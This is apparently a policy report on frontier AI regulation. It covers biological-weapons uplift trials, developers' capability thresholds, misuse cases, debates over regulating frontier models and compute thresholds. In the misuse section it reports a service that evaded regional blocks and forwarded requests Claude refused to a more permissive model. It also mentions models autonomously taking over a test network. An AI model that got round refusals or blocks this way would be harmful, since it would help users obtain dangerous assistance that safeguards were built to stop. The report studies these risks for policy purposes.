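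Smaller measures mostly favoured the model group. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the whole workflow, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

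Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks to estimate the effect on a typical one. They found that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If their statistical assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, which runs from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the same analysis puts the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

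The interval is good evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at tasks like these, the trial would probably have shown it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, draws a similar conclusion. But the interval doesn't show that the models were useless. It also comes from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

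A government also cannot judge how likely success is from a ratio alone. A person with a 5% chance who becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed has only a 7% chance. Participants did separate tasks in an equipped laboratory with the materials supplied, so the trial did not test whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body with a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance and did not tell the people assessing the results who had used a model.

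### Would newer models help more?

Many people took the result as proof that novices fail because they lack hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, cast doubt on this after reviewing the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose which pieces of DNA to use, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. But many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

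So bad advice was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do now. It doesn't follow that 41% of novices would succeed with a newer model, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work.

Results have also changed in studies that test people only on paper or at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes two early studies that found no significant effect. In one, the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack with or without the models of summer 2023, and compared how viable their plans were. The other tested GPT-4. By 2026, however, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks as novices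 with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The studies used different tasks, so they don't show a clear trend, but the newer result is large enough to take seriously.

Much of a model's knowledge still seems not to reach the user. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and novices with models scored 28%. Recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some of the gap between novices with models and models alone may come from differences between the models, but novices also have to ask the right question and recognise the right answer.

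Trials with 2026 models have so far tested planning. In an Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists using Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the newer AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. That seems too confident, because the company also says the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, which are both reasons not to draw any firm conclusion.

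No one appears to have published a full laboratory trial with 2026 models, though Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some. Even a large uplift in such a trial might not mean an equally large increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They evidently expected the other barriers to limit much of the effect.

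### How developers reach their judgements

Developers can't wait for these trials, because they release models every few months. OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" capability in biology since July 2025, meaning they might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models could give such help.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. These thresholds trigger safeguards under the company's own policy, which doesn't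 settle whether the law should use similar ones.

In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated its new model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. It reached the same two findings for Opus 5 in July, and later treated Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too. The CB-1 finding is partly a precaution. In its 1 September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models as if they did.

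The same card shows how the company decides. Experts use the model, usually a version without safeguards, to try to develop catastrophic scenarios. They then rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median score was 2, which means its help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so the choice of reviewers can matter a lot.

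In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. These results support the CB-1 finding.

Evidence on the second threshold is more mixed. In an exercise on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, five teams each paired a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. The model seems to have substituted for scarce expertise, although designing a defence on paper is easier than developing a weapon, and the specialists still noticed problems that the model missed. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, got the scale of some things wrong by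 a factor of ten or more, and gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses.

Outsiders contributed to much of this work. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop tests, and the Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise with Anthropic. In February, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, took part in Anthropic's red teaming of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. (Red teaming means trying to make a model do harm to find its weaknesses.) These contributors helped with testing, which is different from checking the conclusion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the conclusion, but only from public evidence. It also draws attention to Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Outsiders would find these evaluations hard to repeat.

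Anthropic also writes its own thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed CB-2 from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced actors sounds closer to the old wording than to the new. That raises the question of whether the model would have crossed the earlier threshold.

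Anthropic publishes enough for others to dispute its findings. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### What trained researchers have used models for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the best public evidence of real use. It describes five cases from the company's own monitoring, all involving working scientists. One group, whose plans included making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, reached Claude through a service that evaded Anthropic's regional blocks. When Claude refused a request, the service sent it to a more permissive model from another company. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

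Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's entire grant application on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system.

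None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. The same research could lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. But in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed the report before its release, calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. He may know more than the public does, but the published details don't establish that these were weapons developers. They do show that capable laboratories with links to governments want these models enough to hide who they are, so whether the models help trained groups is a more pressing question than the novice trials suggest.

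### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

Sceptics can point out that nobody has yet traced a biological attack to a language model, and that the tests that alarm people mostly measure knowledge. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told The New York Times that the worrying answers their chatbots gave to experts reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist. Restrictions can also hinder drug development, which uses the same knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient.

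Worried experts reply that public information is not the same as usable advice. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that asking one question and getting everything put together is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. When the Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested a chatbot, it gave him further steps in an attack scenario without being asked and, he said, answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The experts also worry that even if almost nobody wants to cause a pandemic, a tool with hundreds of millions of users will reach some of the people who do.

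Both sides accept that today's models can't turn an average person into a competent virologist. They disagree about how long this will remain true and how much risk is tolerable in the meantime. The trial supports the sceptics' view of how much mid-2025 models help novices. The evidence on newer models and trained users tends to support the worried side, but it comes largely from planning exercises and developers' own assessments.

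### How the biological threat differs from the cyber threat

SFist reports that Amodei ranks biological weapons as his greatest concern because of their destructive potential and the difficulty of defending against them. A company can often restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack, but no one can reverse the deaths from an infectious disease, which can keep spreading after the attacker has lost all control of it. Defences against disease also take longer to reach people. A software company can send out a fix within hours or days of finding a flaw, while a new vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and distributed.

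But AI can currently do less in biology than in computing. A hacking agent can find out almost at once whether its program works and try again for very little money, which is partly why models could take over AISI's Zero Energy network without human help. Living cells take days to grow, and somebody still has to do the work by hand or have access to an automated laboratory. Biology has no equivalent of Zero Energy, where testers can safely watch a model carry out a whole attack, and nothing comparable to the hundreds of real break-ins that investigators have linked to AI tools.

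Governments face a harder decision about biology than about cyber threats because, while they can adjust cyber policy as they learn from attacks what models contribute, the first clear proof that models add to biological threats might be an outbreak. That is a good argument for some precaution even when the evidence is weak. It doesn't establish how much, because almost any restriction would look justified if the imagined harm were large enough.

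### Specialised biological tools

Rules for frontier models would miss some of the relevant AI, such as biological design tools, which are trained on data like DNA or protein sequences instead of mainly on text. These tools predict what a sequence will do or propose new sequences. The Stanford researcher Brian Hie used one, Evo, to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He told The New York Times that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also create new toxins. The drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules did so in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review.

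A biological design tool can be small and have almost no general ability, yet outperform a much larger model at its specific task. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a study in which specialised models beat general-purpose DNA models at predicting how active genes are and which mutations change that activity. Those general-purpose models were not chatbots, so the study doesn't compare design tools with Claude or GPT. It is still a reason not to assume that the largest model is always the most dangerous.

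Design tools are also limited because they only produce proposals. Someone has to choose a sensible target, build the design and test whether it works, and most novices couldn't do any of this. The tools therefore matter mainly for trained groups, at least for now.

Frontier models could change that by making specialised tools easier to build and use. In one case in Anthropic's misuse report, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to assemble a collection of venom toxins and then to build a system for generating optimised versions of them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the collection also covered toxins that paralyse. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company later banned the account for evading its regional restrictions,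 but by then the researcher had a specialised tool and may well be able to keep using it without Claude.

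## Why regulate frontier models separately?

The argument for regulating frontier models separately is that a few models could cause harm that ordinary law can't repair, and that their developers are best placed to prevent it. It rests on five claims. The possible harm is very large and hard to reverse. The dangerous capability arises in training, and the businesses that later use the model can't see or remove it. Few companies train such models, and they can afford the cost of complying. Most everyday harms come from how people use AI, so rules about uses can deal with them. Governments hold threat intelligence that companies lack. Critics dispute all five. Together, the claims make a good case for requiring frontier developers to test their models and report what they find, but a weaker case for letting a government decide what they may release.

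### A very large harm that is hard to reverse

Most law on dangerous products takes effect after harm has occurred. Injured people sue, a court orders compensation, and the prospect of paying makes companies careful. This works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, as it could in a pandemic.

In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (The Regulatory Review), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, proposes a test for which dangers need new rules. He asks whether AI lets people do something that was previously impossible or that only well-resourced groups could do. He thinks biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks pass the test, while deepfakes fail because they are a more convincing version of an old deception. His claim that AI could let people without much scientific training develop biological weapons goes further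 than the evidence from the novice laboratory trial supports.

The best-known objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that governments should treat it as one, not as an impending superintelligence. They reject the usual argument from catastrophe, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, or calculate it from a model, as poker players do with the odds of a hand. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.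 They would instead invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Better software repairs and tighter control of dangerous biological materials, for example, would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper written before Order 14409, describes an intervention as more "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. An emergency order blocking a model's release would have all three. A statute requiring developers to publish their test results would restrict them much less and would go through normal lawmaking.

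Supporters of frontier regulation can reply that uncertainty is a reason to find out more. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a frontier regime should, at least for now, mainly help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Policymakers can justify that without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they favour transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and the two sides mainly disagree about restrictions.

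The evidence on cyberattacks has also changed since 2025. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), the same two authors concede that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields like cybersecurity. They now think urgent action is needed, though they still want it to focus mostly on defences and better control of AI agents.

### A capability that arises in training

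Hacking skill overlaps with programming skill, so a developer can produce a model that is good at hacking without intending to. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, predicts that progress in biological research will help criminals and hostile states in much the same way. Leicht's *Locked Down* says developers are already applying the techniques they refined on software to the life sciences.

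A business that buys access to a closed model can't inspect its parameters or test it without its safeguards. A letting agency that uses a frontier model for its correspondence would have no practical way to learn that the model could also take over a company network, and no reason to look. The developer can find out before anyone else has the model.

The main objection is that a model lacks the context needed to judge whether a request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends fraudulent messages to steal passwords. The attacker might ask a model to summarise someone's social media posts and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and only the attacker's own program connects them, so a model asked to write the email can't tell phishing from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong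 downstream, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan support frontier regulation, but they point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a developer's tests may not reveal everything a customer can build with the model.

These are good reasons not to expect developers to prevent all misuse, but weaker reasons against making them test their models and warn people. Phishing suits the objection unusually well because every step looks innocent. By contrast, when the Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network, they had only a broad objective, and no human attacker had to break the work into harmless-looking pieces. A developer can test for an ability like that before release. Email filters work partly because defenders have had decades to study fraudulent email, and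 defenders would have much less time to prepare for a new kind of attack if nobody warned them.

Regulation can also give duties to more than one party. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to each secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in sharing the burden, but the proposal fits the way people build AI products.

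### Few developers, and a cost they can bear

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms develop frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Rules that covered only those firms would spare almost every other business the cost of complying. Some of that cost is fixed, because even a small company has to work out what the law requires, keep records and perhaps pay for an audit.

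Suppose a rule costs every company it covers $300,000 a year, and it covers both a ten-person software firm with revenue of $2 million and a frontier laboratory with revenue of $500 million. The $500 million figure matches a threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would cover operators earning at least that much from a system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The other numbers are invented.

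| Hypothetical company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-person software firm | $2 million | $300,000 | 15% |
| Frontier laboratory | $500 million | $300,000 | 0.06% |

If the small firm normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the rule turns a profit of $200,000 into a loss of $100,000. The same share of the laboratory's revenue, 15%, would be $75 million. The laboratory would probably pay more than the small firm because it has more to test, but even a bill a hundred times larger, $30 million, would take only 6% of its revenue.

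The example shows how a fixed cost works, not how large real costs are. Frazier says broad AI rules disproportionately harm small and mid-sized firms, but he gives no figures. Even with an exemption, small firms may be harmed indirectly if the developer raises its prices or delays a product they rely on.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the association's chief economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the saving therefore depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The association is an interested party,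 and its estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of rules that apply only to frontier developers.

Critics also doubt that supervising a few companies would contain the danger. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have closed the gap with the frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a few months at most. They argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the hard-to-obtain physical material that nuclear weapons need. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to restrict open-weight models and then license new releases. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such controls where the restrictions would stop.

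The history of encryption is one reason to ask why frontier models should be regulated separately. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early evaluations, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. A duty to report test results is also useful even if a rival catches up soon afterwards. So the small number of frontier developers is a reason to get early warning from them, but controlling them may not stop others from getting the capability.

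Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that mandates can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. This could happen, particularly if the standard is a checklist. But the argument assumes that companies would otherwise do more. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are skeptical of regulating models, say they had been too confident that AI companies would take even basic precautions to control their agents.

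### Everyday harms and rules about use

Use-based regulation, such as rules on AI in hiring, attaches duties to what someone does with AI, regardless of the model. Frazier uses the term "boring AI" for products such as scheduling software, business analytics and educational tutors. He thinks consumer protection and anti-discrimination law can handle most of the harm they cause.

Some people would regulate only how AI is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that advocates of use-based regulation say it protects innovation by letting developers experiment without licences or technical standards. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view, approving of regulators' emphasis on use over development, with exceptions such as transparency. But breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, so another rule against doing it with AI would add little.

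Rules about uses can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider them just as onerous as rules about models, and often much more so. They cite the EU AI Act and a group of US state bills that followed it. Such laws make customers pay to comply, which discourages them from adopting AI at all. Part of the problem is that lawmakers often regulate by sector. If a law labels insurance "high-risk", it may cover both a program that decides claims and one that reads scanned forms, although Narayanan and Kapoor observe that these tasks carry very different risks. A rule aimed at a particular harmful act, like the Take It Down Act, avoids this problem.

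Existing law has gaps, as Frazier acknowledges. Software can infer a pregnancy from someone's purchases or depression from the way they write. Privacy law relies heavily on consent, but people can't meaningfully consent to reveal something they don't know they are revealing. An everyday application could cause this new problem, and a frontier law wouldn't address it if the application ran on a non-frontier model.

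Some critics therefore say that focusing on the frontier neglects the people AI already harms through discrimination, fraud and deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophes. Sexton wants frontier rules but considers them insufficient, and he also wants the law to make clear that people are responsible for the AI agents they use. Agents built on less capable models are already a serious problem, since most of the ARTEX attackers seem to have used cheap DeepSeek models.

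A legislature can pass both kinds of law, so the charge doesn't defeat the case for a separate regime. A reviewer of Narayanan and Kapoor's work points out in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, that scepticism about catastrophes doesn't count against rules on present harms either. But the charge would become much stronger if Congress passed frontier rules and, in return, stopped states from regulating everyday AI. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool could then be worse off than before. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier developers, would not go that far. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill, as introduced, would limit new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

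### What governments know

An AI company can see what its customers ask for, but an intelligence agency may know who those customers really are or which weapons a hostile group is trying to build. The government can also combine information from competing companies. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the executive branch act as a clearinghouse that helps set priorities and shares security guidelines.

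Companies also know a lot about AI-assisted attacks, and sometimes discover them first. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee that her team works by "building the most complete threat picture" (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Her description of her own team is not neutral, but private companies did produce much of the public evidence on these attacks. Anthropic uncovered the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike attributed attacks involving ARTEX to Chinese groups.

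Even so, each company mostly sees its own customers and systems. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, a service took requests that Claude had refused and sent them to another company's model. A government could combine both companies' records and compare them with classified information that it can't give to either. This is a good reason to share intelligence and test models jointly. It isn't a reason to let the agencies that hold the classified information decide which models reach the public, especially since outsiders can't check the agencies' reasons.

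Officials disagree about who should be in charge. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, describes the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fighting over the role in the weeks after Mythos Preview appeared.

### When "cybersecurity" replaces the argument

In Lawfare's *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (October 2026), the legal scholar Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen welcome Congress's interest in frontier models but warn that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Fidler describes the wider pattern in a law review article whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026). She argues that once policymakers present an issue as a security threat, security seems to override every other consideration, people defer to specialists, and it becomes harder to see who made the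 choices and why.

Her examples include antitrust rules and laws on children's use of social media. A model that can break into networks is a cybersecurity problem in a much more literal sense, but the word still settles very little. Fidler and Kristoffersen list three bills that respond to frontier AI by giving power to different people. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt models. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave a shutdown power with private companies. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the Commerce Department and independent auditors. All three bills' sponsors can say they are protecting the country from dangerous AI, so they need another argument for who should hold the power.

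Lawmakers acting urgently can also write a law that doesn't cover the problem they meant to address. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it.

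Lawmakers still have some reason to act quickly, because models' cyber skills improve within months and waiting for complete evidence is risky. They could do so and still explain which danger each duty addresses and why they chose a particular agency to enforce it.

### Who holds which position

The Trump administration wants light, national rules. Its March 2026 framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and an executive order three months earlier had set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The administration also accepted in Order 14409 that models with advanced cyber skills need separate treatment, though on a voluntary basis. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan and has since left the White House, opposes both nationalising the laboratories and licensing their models. But in *No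 to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he says it is clear from Mythos that leaving the companies alone is unlikely to work either.

Republicans in Congress are divided. Moran and Jay Obernolte have each sponsored a frontier bill with a Democrat, and Kennedy wrote his own, which fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked (The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*). In July 2025 nearly all Senate Republicans voted with Democrats, 99 to 1, to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

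Leading House Democrats want federal frontier rules that states may exceed. Lieu, who joins the party's House leadership in January, told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards, Broadband Breakfast reports. In November, Lori Trahan, Obernolte's partner on the FRONTIER Act, released a summary of a proposal that would keep more protective state laws in force. She and Obernolte also argue that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", so they disagree with Lieu's choice of Homeland Security.

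California and New York have passed laws that regulate frontier developers, while Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026 after its governor rejected the CCIA's request for a veto.

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June, the same week that a House discussion draft appeared (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Their support deserves some weight because the rules would bind them. But it doesn't prove that a particular rule is good, because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would hurt a smaller competitor.

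Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest civil-liberties case against strong controls in essays published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. They fear that such controls would permanently expand government power over what people may build, publish and research. The institute does not necessarily share their views.

Many open-source developers see wide access as a form of defence. Reason reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" after OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems.

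## Can training compute and company size mark the boundary?

Training compute and company size can mark a rough boundary, and California's frontier law, which New York and Illinois have largely followed, uses both. Compute offers an early and fairly easy way to identify models that deserve a closer look. But it is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is, and it gets weaker as developers learn to build capable models with less compute. Company size changes more slowly, and a size threshold exempts almost all ordinary businesses. Lawmakers usually measure size partly by revenue, though, so the threshold can miss a laboratory that spends billions of dollars before it has much to sell.

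### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it chooses before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model processes. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token.

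Here are two invented models, compared with the thresholds in EU and US law:

| Hypothetical model | Calculation | Training compute | Above the EU line (10²⁵)? | Above the US line (10²⁶)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| 49 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) | 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

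The second model processes 50% more text than the first but needs only about a fourteenth of the compute. It could still have 1 trillion parameters in total, with 49 billion active. In that case, someone who mistakenly put the total into the formula would get 1.8 × 10²⁶ and place the model above both lines.

The formula covers pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that this later training took 10 to 20% of total compute, compared with about 1% when lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds. Within that 10 to 20% range, the second model could fall on either side of the EU line. Its total compute is 9.8 × 10²⁴, just below the line, if later training is 10% of the total, and 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above it, if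 later training is 20%.

### Where the 10²⁶ line came from

President Biden's 2023 order set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ training operations until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller technical test. It set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold would have helped cover small biological design tools, but later US laws and bills on frontier models have not kept it.

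According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market in 2023 had crossed the general compute threshold. The threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that its supporters meant it as a rough way to capture the next generation of models. No research had shown that models above it were especially likely to be catastrophically dangerous.

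California legislators used the same compute threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill, but changed the test that accompanied it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of the bill. The version that passed the state Senate in May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have covered newer models that reached the same ability with less compute. After critics said that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. Because computing gets cheaper, some models above 10²⁶ operations would eventually have cost less than that to train, and the bill would no longer have covered them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

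California's later law, SB 53, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and also covered distilled models. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and that Illinois's SB 315 matches that language.

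The federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would use the same number. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A temporary figure in an order that President Trump revoked has therefore become the standard American threshold. Agreement on a number lets a developer do one calculation for several states, but it isn't evidence that the number is right.

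### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

EU law treats compute as evidence of a model's capability. Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

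The European Commission can add a model below the compute line to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can also change the compute line as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

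These rules would put the invented trillion-parameter model in the class unless its developer could show that it didn't belong there. The invented 49-billion-parameter model would stay outside unless the Commission designated it. Under the placeholder in Biden's order, by contrast, a general-purpose model was covered if and only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

The European approach can correct mistakes in both directions, but it creates some uncertainty because the developer of the smaller model can't know from its own calculation whether the Commission will designate the model. The comparison with the most advanced models is also poorly suited to national security, because a model keeps its hacking skills when better ones appear, yet its developer would then find it easier to argue that it no longer belongs in the class.

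### What compute tells a regulator

Regulators can't test a model before it exists, so a rule that applies before or during training has to measure something else. Compute is a natural choice because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this made frontier development fairly transparent and predictable. Regulators could follow the resources to see which companies were training larger models, and use scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, to predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

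*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a high compute threshold also spares small companies without a separate exemption. Lawmakers could instead use the number of parameters or the size of the training data, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* favours compute because it tracks performance more closely and is hard to manipulate.

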